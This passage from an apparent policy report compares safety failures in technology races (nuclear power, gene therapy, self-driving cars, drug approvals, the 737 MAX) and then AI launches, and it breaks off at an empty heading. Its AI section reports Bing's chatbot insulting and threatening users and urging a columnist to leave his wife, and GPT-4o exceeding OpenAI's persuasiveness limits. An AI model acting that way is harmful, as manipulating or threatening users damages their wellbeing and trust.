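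A paper from the think tank AIER (2026) puts much of the blame on government, for subsidies that encouraged too many designs and for "activist regulation" that raised costs. This has some merit, since a plant left half-built for an extra year accrues interest without selling any electricity. But some of the new requirements dealt with issues left unresolved in the rush to build. The 1971 cooling rules added about $4 million to a typical reactor, a little over 1 per cent of the estimated cost of a large one at the time. Montgomery and Quirk also cite two plants where inadequate original designs contributed to the delays and rebuilding.

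AIER dates the end of new US reactor orders to 1979, the year of the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Official figures show only 13 orders from 1975 to 1978, the last two in 1978. The boom had therefore ended before the accident, although the accident made a revival much harder.

At Three Mile Island a valve stuck open, cooling water escaped, and operators who misread the situation cut the emergency cooling to a trickle. About half the core melted. The containment building held, very little radiation escaped, and studies over two decades found no rise in cancer attributable to the accident. Similar malfunctions had already occurred at other plants, but nobody had collected the reports and passed on the lesson. An industry that builds dozens of large plants before studying the first few is especially likely to miss such warnings. A link between the price war and the accident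 is plausible but not established. The surviving record does not show either manufacturer dropping a safety test to beat the other.

The nuclear boom led to many cancelled projects. Global Energy Monitor's *U.S. nuclear power cancellations outpace existing and future capacity* puts cancelled American plans at 172 gigawatts, against 130 gigawatts of operating, retired and prospective plants. But the boom also produced most of the 94 reactors that Dalton (2025), in *US Continues To Operate Largest Fleet Of Commercial Nuclear Plants In World*, counted as running in 2024. The safety reviews may also have been worth the delays, since *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that reactors with longer operating-licence reviews later reported fewer safety events.

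### Gene therapy

Gene therapy treats a disease by putting genetic material into a patient's cells, usually with a virus altered to carry it. Researchers had proposed the idea by 1972, and the first approved trial began in 1990 at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Doctors took blood cells from a four-year-old girl with a severe immune disorder, added the gene she lacked, and returned the cells to her. She did well, but she also kept taking the standard drug, so it was hard to tell how much the gene therapy had helped.

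Five years later there were 106 approved gene therapy trials, and 597 people had received transferred genes. Companies had no products to launch, but they could announce trials in patients and tell investors that their treatments had left the laboratory. Brown's *Industry Researchers Decry Tone Of NIH Gene Therapy Panel Report* describes a panel's complaint that companies were using trials this way. By then industry was spending more on the field than the NIH, which spent about $200 million a year.

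#### A warning four years before the first death

The NIH's panel on gene therapy reported in December 1995. Harold Varmus, the NIH's director, had asked the geneticists Stuart Orkin and Arno Motulsky to lead the review, partly because he worried that scientists and journalists were making exaggerated claims. Orkin and Motulsky thought that gene therapy had extraordinary long-term potential, but they concluded in *Report and Recommendations of the Panel to Assess the NIH Investment* (1995) that no trial had yet definitely shown that it helped patients. Researchers had not even permanently corrected a genetic disease in an animal with gene therapy.

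The report blamed "overselling" by investigators and their university, government and company sponsors for a widespread belief that gene therapy was further along than it was. Viral carriers delivered genes to too few cells, and researchers did not understand how the body reacted to them. Many trials lacked proper controls or a clear measure of success, and only a minority seemed likely to produce useful basic knowledge. The 106 approved trials included 597 people, an average of fewer than six each, which was too few to reveal any but the most common side effects.

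Orkin and Motulsky recommended more laboratory work on carriers and diseases, more restraint in public, and no special funding for the field. According to Strickland, Varmus later told a meeting of gene therapists that researchers had taken this advice seriously. The panel could advise on how the NIH spent its money, but it could not stop a trial that a company paid for.

Gene therapy nevertheless faced more safety checks than most new technologies. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, had to permit each trial. An NIH committee examined proposals in public, and an ethics board at each hospital reviewed the plans. A separate review of the committee, NIH's *Executive Summary of Findings and Recommendations* (1995), concluded that the field deserved special treatment because it might alter human genes and create new viruses that could spread. Two years later the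 NIH gave up its power to approve or reject individual trials, leaving those decisions to the FDA, though the committee continued to discuss novel proposals.

#### Jesse Gelsinger and the missing reports

On 17 September 1999, Jesse Gelsinger died at the University of Pennsylvania, four days after doctors infused an altered virus into an artery supplying his liver. He was 18 and had a mild form of a disease that stops the liver from clearing ammonia, which he controlled with diet and medicine. The trial tested safety and was not meant to cure him. His immune system reacted violently to the virus, and his organs failed. *CRISPR Gene Therapy* notes that two monkeys had died of similar liver damage during the treatment's development, although researchers at the time considered such viruses reasonably safe.

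The FDA suspended all eight of the university institute's gene therapy trials in January 2000, citing "numerous serious deficiencies" in how it monitored them, as The Scientist's *Gene Therapy Institute Faces Uphill Battle* reported. The FDA also found that the researchers had not promptly told it of serious side effects in earlier volunteers. The institute's director, James Wilson, had founded a company that helped fund the institute's research. The university paid the government $514,000 in a settlement, and Wilson accepted restrictions on his research with human subjects.

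Other researchers then sent in overdue reports. California Healthline's *Gene Therapy* counted 691 serious adverse events, of which only 39, fewer than 6 per cent, had reached the NIH on time. The NIH had never seen the other 652. Gene therapy did not necessarily cause all of these events, since many volunteers were already gravely ill and some would have died or got worse in any trial. But reporting is meant to let someone outside the trial work out which events the treatment caused, and for seven years nobody at the NIH had been able to do so.

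Commercial interest and professional ambition give researchers reasons to keep bad news quiet, and in Gelsinger's case better reporting might have stopped the trial before he joined it. There is much less evidence that a rival's timetable hurried the doctors. More generally, the enthusiasm of the early 1990s pushed researchers into human trials while the carriers were still poorly understood, as Orkin and Motulsky had warned.

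#### The lean years and the return

A French trial successfully treated children whose immune systems did not work, but it soon showed a danger that no short test could have found. In August 2002 doctors found that one child had developed a condition like leukaemia, and a second case followed within months. The virus had inserted its gene next to one that can cause cancer when switched on. Five children eventually developed leukaemia across trials of this kind, and one died. *Biological Barriers for Drug Delivery and Development of Innovative Therapeutic Approaches* records a sixth case 15 years later. Delaying the treatment until researchers had ruled out this risk would have meant withholding it for well over a decade from children who could die without it.

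In January 2003 the FDA halted only trials that used this type of virus in blood stem cells, and it eased the ban in April after a meeting of its advisers, according to *DNA as Therapeutics; an Update*. The rest of the field could continue but had lost much of its momentum. Live Science's *A tragic gene therapy death that stalled the field for a decade* (2025) says Gelsinger's death led to needed changes to trials and to scepticism that held up research for years. *Small populations, big impact* argues that reactions to press coverage of such cases are sometimes disproportionate and delay treatments for patients who have no others.

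It is hard to know how many of the lean years the reaction caused. The problems that the 1995 panel listed would have taken years to solve even if nobody had died. European regulators approved their first gene therapy in 2012, for a rare inherited disorder of fat metabolism, 22 years after the first trial. Its maker withdrew it five years later for lack of demand, but better treatments followed. Scientific American describes a trial in seven children, one of whom died of the disease being treated. A year after surgery, the other six could control their heads and four could sit up unaided. The Scientist reported that by the 2010s an expert panel was advising the NIH to relax its special review of gene therapy trials and spend the effort on newer technologies.

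### Self-driving cars

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran three races for driverless vehicles between 2004 and 2007. Google hired several engineers who had done well in them and started its own project in 2009. Better image recognition then made driverless cars seem close, and companies began to promise dates. In December 2015 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said complete autonomy was about two years away. Ford promised in 2016 to put cars without steering wheels into a ride-hailing service by 2021. General Motors, which had bought the start-up Cruise, announced in 2017 that it would launch driverless taxis in big cities in 2019. All three companies missed their dates.

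Rivals made their announcements about self-driving cars within days of one another. Ford announced its plan on 16 August 2016. Two days later the ride-hailing company Uber said it was buying Otto, a start-up working on self-driving lorries, and would soon carry passengers in Pittsburgh in self-driving cars with a human ready to take over. A week after that, the start-up nuTonomy began offering rides to selected members of the public in Singapore, about three weeks before Uber's began in Pittsburgh. A promise for 2021 was easy to make in 2016, so the cluster is better evidence of competition for attention and investors than of how close anyone was to a working product.

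Safety checks on self-driving cars varied by state, because the federal government does not approve new cars before they go on sale and each state decides who may test on its roads. States were also competing to attract the companies, which were competing with each other. In December 2016 California cancelled the registrations of 16 self-driving Uber cars because the company had refused to apply for a test permit. Uber moved them to Arizona, where the governor welcomed the company and the state required no special permit.

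#### Uber's crash in Arizona

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a wide road. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving car. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed what the car's computer had done.

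1. The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, which was enough time to stop.

2. The software kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to unknown object to bicycle. Each time it discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crossing.

3. When the software recognised the danger, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it waited a further second before acting. Uber had added this delay to prevent needless emergency braking.

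4. The human operator, who was supposed to take over, had been watching a television programme on a phone.

The car was a Volvo with its own automatic braking system. Uber disabled that system whenever Uber's computer was driving, so that the two wouldn't interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three.

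The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's inattention, and that contributing factors included Uber's weak safety management and Arizona's poor oversight. Uber had no dedicated safety manager, and in late 2017 it had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. It regarded the second person mainly as a note-taker, but a second person also makes it less likely that nobody is watching the road.

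The NTSB did not list competition among the causes of the Uber crash, so the crash is better evidence that weak safety work causes harm than that competition weakens safety work. Uber stopped testing on public roads for about nine months and put two people back in each car when it resumed. It gave up its self-driving division in 2020.

#### Cruise and Waymo in the same city

San Francisco later provided a rough comparison. On 10 August 2023, California's regulators allowed Cruise and Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, to charge for driverless rides there at any hour.

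Cruise was expanding quickly and had announced plans for many other cities. Eight days after the decision, the state asked it to halve its San Francisco fleet after one of its cars collided with a fire engine. On 2 October a car with a human driver struck a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her too. The Cruise car stopped, but its software had misjudged the type of collision, and the car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

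Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning. They showed officials a video of the crash, over connections that sometimes failed, but did not mention the dragging. California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, and the company stopped driverless service nationwide. A law firm that investigated for Cruise blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Cruise later admitted to submitting a false report to federal investigators and paid a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion, and cited the cost of expansion and growing competition.

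Waymo received the same permission on the same day and kept its permits. It had expanded more slowly, opening a fully driverless service to the public near Phoenix in 2020 and adding cities one or two at a time. By February 2026 it was by far the largest robotaxi operator in the United States, providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas.

Over 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025, Waymo counted about 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same cities. The company made the comparison itself, but it publishes the underlying data, and the difference is too large for small errors of method to explain. The record on deaths is far less certain, because American drivers average a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles and so would have had only one or two over that distance.

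The record also has flaws. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, when children might have been crossing. Although engineers can correct such a fault in every car at once, every car has it until they do.

Waymo's success does not prove that companies succeed by going slowly. Google's parent company could afford to fund it for years without sales, and a start-up that moved as slowly would probably have run out of money. Waymo also had a head start because Google began the project in 2009. But Ford and General Motors gained no lasting advantage from announcing early dates, because neither had a driverless service ready by the date it promised.

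### How far three cases can go

These booms are famous partly because something went wrong in them. Microwave ovens and laser eye surgery also spread quickly among competing companies, but with much less trouble, and few people write histories of booms like that. The three cases can therefore show how a boom may lead to harm, but not how often it does.

Earlier technology booms help rule out some simple explanations. Orders for nuclear plants had stopped before the accident at Three Mile Island, so accidents do not always end booms. A race can also matter when rivals do not launch products on the same day, as when General Electric and Westinghouse competed through contracts for plants that would take years to build.

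In each boom, people who knew of a safety problem kept it from those whose job was to act on it. The AEC hid problems found in its cooling tests, gene therapy researchers hid their volunteers' illnesses, and Cruise hid that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Rivalry may have encouraged the secrecy, but the AEC had no rival. An organisation publicly committed to a technology has reasons to hide bad news even without competitors.

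Each case also differs from AI in a way that limits the comparison. Reactors took several years to build, so a bad design spread slowly, while an AI company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day. The company can also find and fix a fault much faster. Gene therapists needed the FDA's permission before treating their first patient, but American AI companies need no equivalent licence to release a model. Police can inspect a crashed car at the scene, but when a chatbot gives someone bad medical advice, there may be no physical evidence and nobody may ever report it.

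| | Nuclear power | Gene therapy | Self-driving cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| What set off the boom | A fixed price below cost, 1963 | The first approved trial, 1990 | Better image recognition and dated promises, 2015–18 |
| How fast rivals followed | Twelve turnkey plants in three years | 106 approved trials in five years | Three announcements in ten days, August 2016 |
| What checks existed | One overloaded agency that also promoted the technology | FDA permission and NIH review, with few reports of harm on time | State rules, strict in California and loose in Arizona |
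| What ended or slowed it | Rising costs, delays and weaker demand | Weak results, a death and leukaemia cases | Missed dates, high costs and two notorious crashes |

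## Does racing to launch make products less safe?

To measure how much harm rushing causes, researchers need many similar products, some rushed and some not, and a score for each that does not depend on its maker's opinion. Biologists and drug regulators keep records of this kind. None of these records concern AI, and the drug regulators were working to meet deadlines rather than to beat competitors.

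### Protein structures

Biologists deposit the three-dimensional shapes of proteins in a public archive called the Protein Data Bank. To work out a shape, they usually grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and fit a model to the resulting pattern. Each deposit has technical scores, such as resolution, which is like the sharpness of a photograph. The first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit, so teams that suspect they have rivals have a reason to hurry.

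Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, compared the scores of about 16,000 structures. They could not see how much competition each team expected, so they estimated how attractive each protein was by predicting its citations from facts a team would know in advance, such as the protein's organism and the number of papers that already mentioned it. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

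Projects on the attractive proteins were over 60 per cent more likely to end in a race between teams than projects on the unattractive ones, though only about one project in ten did. Teams finished the attractive proteins about two and a half months, or 11 per cent, sooner. Their structures scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower on quality, so a typical unattractive protein had a better structure than roughly three-quarters of the attractive ones.

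Adjusting for protein size, in case attractive proteins are harder to solve, shrank the quality gap by only about a tenth. The same senior scientists also did worse work on their attractive proteins than on their others. Hill and Stein also looked at "structural genomics" groups, which receive public money to fill gaps in the archive and publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures. They estimate that the quality gap between attractive and unattractive proteins was about 0.65 standard deviations in ordinary laboratories and 0.26 in these groups. If the genomics groups feel no pressure to be first, haste accounts for about 60 per cent of the gap in ordinary laboratories, and difficulty or something else accounts for the rest.

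The loss of quality seems large for a saving of two and a half months. But Hill and Stein measure time only from the day a team collects its X-ray data, so their figures leave out any time a team saved earlier by settling for its first usable crystal instead of growing a better one. They also ran a survey experiment with scientists in several fields, randomly varying how much competition each expected on a project. Those who expected more competition chose to work faster and do fewer quality checks. Survey answers are weaker evidence than observed behavior, but here the two agree.

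Working fast did not by itself produce bad protein structures. The genomics groups took about seven months on average, compared with 20 months in ordinary laboratories, and their structures were slightly better. This was partly because they chose smaller proteins and often skipped writing a paper.

Other teams later redid most of the poor structures. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, at about $120,000 per structure. The waste is large, but a poor protein structure rarely injures anyone before another team replaces it.

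### Drugs approved against the clock

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency accepted target dates for its decisions. The target was six months for urgently needed drugs and 12 months for most others, cut to 10 in 1997. Approvals soon clustered just before these dates. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that an urgent drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth.

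Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, had already caused a dispute over these deadlines. In March 2008 he, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that about 14 per cent of drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, compared with 3 per cent of other drugs.

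The FDA objected that its own database gave different approval times, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* reported that the agency's own count showed somewhat more withdrawals among drugs approved just before their deadlines, but too few to rule out chance. Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug reviews, said the FDA would not approve a drug before it was ready and could always refuse one.

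Carpenter replied in July, admitting that his team had left out four or five black box warnings but saying that the FDA's records had missed many too. He also put his raw data online. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15 per cent of 88 last-minute drugs and 5 per cent of 226 others.

The correction cut the ratio from nearly five to three because the numbers are small. The new percentages amount to about 13 troubled drugs in the last-minute group and 11 among the rest. Chance alone would produce a gap in rates that wide less than about once in a hundred tries. If the last-minute drugs had run into trouble as rarely as the rest, about four would have done so instead of 13, so the deadlines might account for about nine troubled drugs in 13 years.

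The 2012 paper covered 337 drugs and tried to account for other differences between the two groups by adjusting for the disease, the drug's novelty and priority, and the company's experience. The odds of a later black box warning were 3.3 times as high for last-minute drugs, and the odds of a safety withdrawal 6.9 times as high. The margins of error are very wide, though, and the odds of withdrawal could plausibly be from 1.5 to 32 times as high.

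Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage happens in the last weeks of a review, when the FDA settles the wording of the label. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff complained about rushing this step. A badly written label can lead doctors to give the wrong dose or combine the drug with another that reacts with it.

Two studies suggest otherwise. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* (Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues) compared drugs from before and after the 1992 law and found no significant difference in how often they received black box warnings. *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017) found that most of the easily measured facts in an FDA review did not predict either outcome. Clark Nardinelli, the FDA economist who had challenged Carpenter in 2008, co-wrote both.

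These results can all be true. The fees paid for more reviewers, so the average review may have improved while the last-minute ones got worse. Or perhaps nobody rushed, and drugs with ambiguous trial results both keep reviewers working until the deadline and cause more problems later. Statistical adjustments can't fully rule this out, because they remove only recorded differences between drugs.

PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval* summarises a later study of about 220 new medicines, which offers some evidence. Over a median of almost 12 years, safety problems were 1.9 times as frequent among medicines approved near a deadline as among the others. They were less than half as frequent among medicines reviewed in under 200 days as among those with longer reviews. As with the genomics groups, the fastest work was not the worst, though quick reviews probably went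 to the drugs with the clearest evidence.

Regulators also seem to rush when no rule tells them to. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) found that almost 19 per cent of drug approvals in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, more than double the average for other months. Approvals also rose in the last ten days of each month, before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and before the Lunar New Year only in Asia. Officials had no targets for these dates, so the economists think they were trying to finish pending work.

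Drugs approved in December later attracted about 20 per cent more reports of side effects than drugs approved for the same disease in the same year. The true figure could be from zero to about 50 per cent in the United States, and from 6 to 32 per cent in Europe. When December was unusually crowded, its drugs did even worse. Cohen and colleagues found no sign that companies timed their weaker applications for the end of the year, or that December drugs were more novel.

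The economists also roughly estimated the deaths. Regulators in America and Europe approve about 77 drugs each December, and a typical drug attracts 1,200 reports, so a 20 per cent increase means about 18,500 extra reports. In the United States 7.6 per cent of reports concern deaths, which gives about 1,400 deaths a year. Other assumptions raise this to 9,000. But a report shows only that someone suspected the drug, and the economists could use only the American data to check whether December drugs were simply more popular. They add that if regulators are generally too cautious, laxer reviews might do more good than harm.

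A company that has promised investors a spring release is in a similar position to a drug regulator facing a year-end deadline, but it also has a rival and much more money at stake. The drug studies suggest that a deadline alone can weaken checking, but they can't show how much competition adds to that effect.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is an unusually well-documented case of a competitor's launch changing how a company designed a dangerous product. In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its short-haul jet with engines that would burn about 15 per cent less fuel. Boeing had been considering an all-new replacement for its short-haul jet, the 737, which was first certified in 1967. In July 2011 American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus jets. Within weeks Boeing dropped the all-new aircraft and committed to putting new engines on the 737.

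The engines were bigger and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. Boeing also wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, which costs airlines money. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required that training. The pilots' manual did not describe MCAS.

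In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight the following March, and 157 people died.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, is the fullest account of Boeing's decisions. Investigators collected about 600,000 pages of records for it, and it lists production pressure first among its themes. The committee found that Boeing was under "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with the A320neo, which led to extensive efforts to cut costs, keep to the schedule and avoid slowing the production line (reprinted in Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*).

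The committee documented how that pressure reached the engineers. Managers kept a clock in a conference room that counted down to the programme's milestones. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS switched on unexpectedly in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing continued to assume that pilots would react within four seconds. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of the responding Boeing employees who checked aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, reported signs of undue pressure.

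The FAA was supposed to catch safety problems that Boeing missed. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) reports that the House committee found FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. After the first crash, the agency calculated that without a fix the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

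The House committee report on the Boeing 737 MAX crashes is limited evidence that competition made the plane less safe. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after the crashes, when the warnings were easier to recognize. They blamed a series of failures, including poor assumptions and weak oversight, and did not claim that competition alone had caused the crashes. Airlines would have wanted to avoid simulator training even without competition from Airbus.

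Still, outsiders know two things about this case that they mostly don't know about the earlier booms. The first is what Boeing planned before its rival's announcement and how that plan changed. The second is that the missing safeguards would have helped, because regulators made Boeing add them before the MAX could fly again. MCAS now compares both sensors and activates only once per event, and pilots train for its failure in a simulator.

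Airbus was in the same race, and the A320neo had no such crashes in those years. The difference may be due to design, management or luck. It also fits the laboratory experiment in which players who fell behind took more risks, since Airbus had moved first and Boeing was trying to win back customers.

### Covid-19 vaccines

In November 2020 three groups reported that their Covid-19 vaccines worked: Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech on the 9th, Moderna on the 16th, and AstraZeneca and the University of Oxford on the 23rd. The FDA authorised the Pfizer vaccine on 11 December and the Moderna vaccine on 18 December. No earlier vaccine had gone from laboratory to public use so quickly.

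The FDA did not relax its requirements to suit Covid-19 vaccine makers. In June 2020 it said that a vaccine must prevent at least half of cases in a placebo-controlled trial. In October it told companies to follow at least half of their volunteers for two months after the last dose before applying. The White House had held up this guidance, which ruled out a vaccine before the presidential election on 3 November, but the FDA published it anyway. Nine companies had already publicly promised to wait for the results of large trials, perhaps because people would refuse a vaccine they did not trust.

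The rush to develop Covid-19 vaccines cost money but left the main safety check, large trials, in place. Pfizer's trial had about 44,000 volunteers and Moderna's 30,000. The companies saved time by overlapping stages that normally follow one another, and by building factories before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Governments placed large orders in advance, so taxpayers bore much of the risk of failure. The virus was also spreading so fast that enough volunteers caught it within months to give a clear result.

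The trials could not detect very rare side effects. In April 2021 American officials paused use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six of nearly seven million recipients developed a rare and dangerous kind of blood clot. A trial would need millions of volunteers to find a risk that small. Officials caught it within weeks because they were monitoring reports of side effects.

Russia, in the same race, approved its Sputnik V vaccine on 11 August 2020 after trials in only 76 people, before its large trial had begun. The published results of that trial were later good, though outside scientists questioned the data. Approving a vaccine before a large trial does not always lead to disaster, but nobody could have known in August how this one would turn out.

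### Airlines after 1978

Until 1978 the American government decided which airlines could fly each route and what they could charge. Congress then ended these controls, and new airlines began competing on price. Many people feared that airlines would skimp on maintenance. But the FAA's safety rules still applied, and accident rates kept falling.

Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calculated that the worldwide risk of dying on a flight was about one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77, one in 750,000 in 1978–87 and one in 1.3 million in 1988–97. These figures include many countries that did not deregulate in 1978, so better aircraft and training probably explain most of the improvement, which deregulation may have slowed but did not stop.

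Some evidence suggests that financial pressure made airlines slightly less safe. The economist Nancy Rose found in 1990 that airlines with lower profits, particularly smaller ones, tended to have more accidents afterwards. ValuJet, a low-cost airline founded in 1993, grew from two aircraft to about 50 in under three years. In February 1996, FAA staff in Atlanta suggested recertifying the airline, but their superiors did not act. That May, a contractor loaded hazardous oxygen generators as cargo on a ValuJet jet, which caught fire and crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. ValuJet had grown beyond the FAA's ability to enforce the rules, which had not changed.

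A fare war between airlines differs from a race to release a new product, but the comparison is useful because airlines also faced real pressure to cut costs.

### When speed costs safety

Several things could explain why haste did more damage in some of these cases than in others.

| Case | Who applied the test | When harm became visible | Who bore the cost of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | Each team judged when its own work was good enough | On deposit, in the scores | Later teams, who redid the work |
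| Drugs near a deadline | The FDA, whose staff had a date to meet | A median of 4.2 years to a drug's first safety problem | Patients, and companies through lawsuits |
| Boeing 737 MAX | The FAA, with much of the checking by Boeing's staff | In the first crash, 17 months after airlines began flying it | Passengers, then Boeing |
| Covid-19 vaccines | The FDA, by standards it had published in advance | Within weeks for rare blood clots | Mostly patients and governments |
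| Airlines after 1978 | The FAA, by its existing rules | At once | Passengers, then airlines and their insurers |

A test that nobody can relax to meet a launch date seems to matter most for safety. Vaccine makers could not shorten the two months of follow-up, so they had to save time elsewhere. But a fixed standard gives little protection if the people who apply it answer to the company that is rushing to launch. Boeing also faced written rules, and both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the MAX had complied with them, but Boeing's own employees did much of the checking, and FAA managers could overrule the experts who objected.

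Liability explains less of the difference between the vaccines and the MAX than one might expect. American law protected vaccine makers from almost all lawsuits over side effects. Boeing had no such protection, and in 2021 it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge over the MAX, on top of the cost of a 20-month grounding. Such costs deter a company only if its managers expect the product to fail, and Boeing's managers apparently did not.

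When harm is quickly visible, a fault has less time to spread, although this doesn't help the first victims. Companies are also less tempted to cut corners, because customers can punish them at once. But five well-known cases are not enough to separate these influences properly, particularly since the cases also differ in technology, regulator and leadership.

Most AI products have no fixed test to pass. No American regulator sets a standard that a model must meet before release. The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but it sets no pass mark and does not require advance approval. Companies' own safety frameworks hold some products back, as when OpenAI delayed parts of its Astra release. But a company can change a threshold it set itself, and a pledge to pause that depends on what competitors do can weaken just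 when a race speeds up.

Some harms from AI take much longer to notice than others. A programmer soon notices code that does not run, but may not notice a security flaw in it for years. Because AI products have hundreds of millions of users, even rare faults should turn up much sooner than they do with a new drug, if someone collects the reports. But the leading companies now replace their models every month or so. If a fault took as long to emerge as the median drug problem, the company would have released dozens of newer models by then, perhaps with the same fault.

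AI companies can lose customers and face lawsuits, but American courts have only begun to decide how product liability law applies to a chatbot's answers. New European Union rules for products sold after 9 December 2026 let people claim compensation for harm from defective software without proving negligence. The rules protect bystanders as well as customers, and cover physical injury, property damage and medically recognised psychological harm. A person whose face appears in a fake intimate image could therefore claim for a diagnosed psychological injury, but not for humiliation alone.

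## Have AI companies cut safety work to meet launch dates?

The evidence on whether AI companies have cut safety work comes from leaks, the companies' own publications and faults that users find. It shows that OpenAI has shortened its testing to meet launch dates, and that Google released a chatbot over the objections of its own reviewers. AI companies have also delayed, restricted or cancelled releases, especially in 2026.

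### Bing and Bard

Microsoft announced a chatbot for its search engine, Bing, on 7 February 2023, ten weeks after ChatGPT came out. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", meaning Google. Within days, users posted conversations in which the chatbot insulted or threatened them. On 16 February the New York Times published the transcript of a two-hour chat in which the chatbot told the columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

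Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, told Roose that such conversations were part of the learning process. Microsoft said that very long chats confused the model, and limited each chat to five questions. But a user in an earlier trial had already complained on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot was rude. In 2024 a former OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft denied this, then confirmed it after the article appeared.

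Google announced its chatbot, Bard, the day before Microsoft's event. An advertisement for Bard contained a factual error about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value the day Reuters reported the error. Google said the mistake showed the importance of rigorous testing, which it was starting that week with outside testers.

Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March 2023. A month later Bloomberg reported that one employee had called it "a pathological liar" in an internal discussion. It also reported that Jen Gennai, who led Google's work on responsible AI, had overruled her own team's finding that Bard was not ready. Gennai responded that she had added to the team's list of risks and passed it to senior managers, who approved a limited "experimental" launch with guardrails and disclaimers.

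The known damage from both launches was mostly embarrassment and wrong answers. But both companies released their products despite hearing objections or complaints from people who had used them.

### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The launch was the company's first big chance to apply the safety framework it had published five months earlier. In July the Washington Post reported, in an article carried by the Sun Journal, that OpenAI had compressed the framework's tests into one week despite complaints from staff. Three people told the newspaper that safety staff had felt pressure to meet the launch date, and that OpenAI had sent invitations to a launch party before testing began.

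OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the testing team said that a week was enough to complete the tests, though the timing had been "squeezed", and that the team had rehearsed for weeks beforehand. Leaders had also agreed to launch an earlier, already tested version if the results were alarming. This was a sensible precaution because it let managers act on a warning without missing the launch date. But it could not help if the testers had too little time to find a problem, and the team had warned OpenAI's internal safety advisers that they would have little time to study the results.

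That September, The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had wanted to launch before Google's conference, and that a later analysis had found GPT-4o more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. In its August safety report, OpenAI had rated the model's persuasiveness as "medium", which permitted release. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as one of the severe risks that its framework tracks (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). OpenAI argued that persuasion called for remedies across society.

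The most serious allegation of harm is in a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o out to beat Google. OpenAI denies causing his death. To connect the shortened testing to the death, a court would need evidence that longer testing would have covered months-long conversations with a distressed teenager.

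### From months to days

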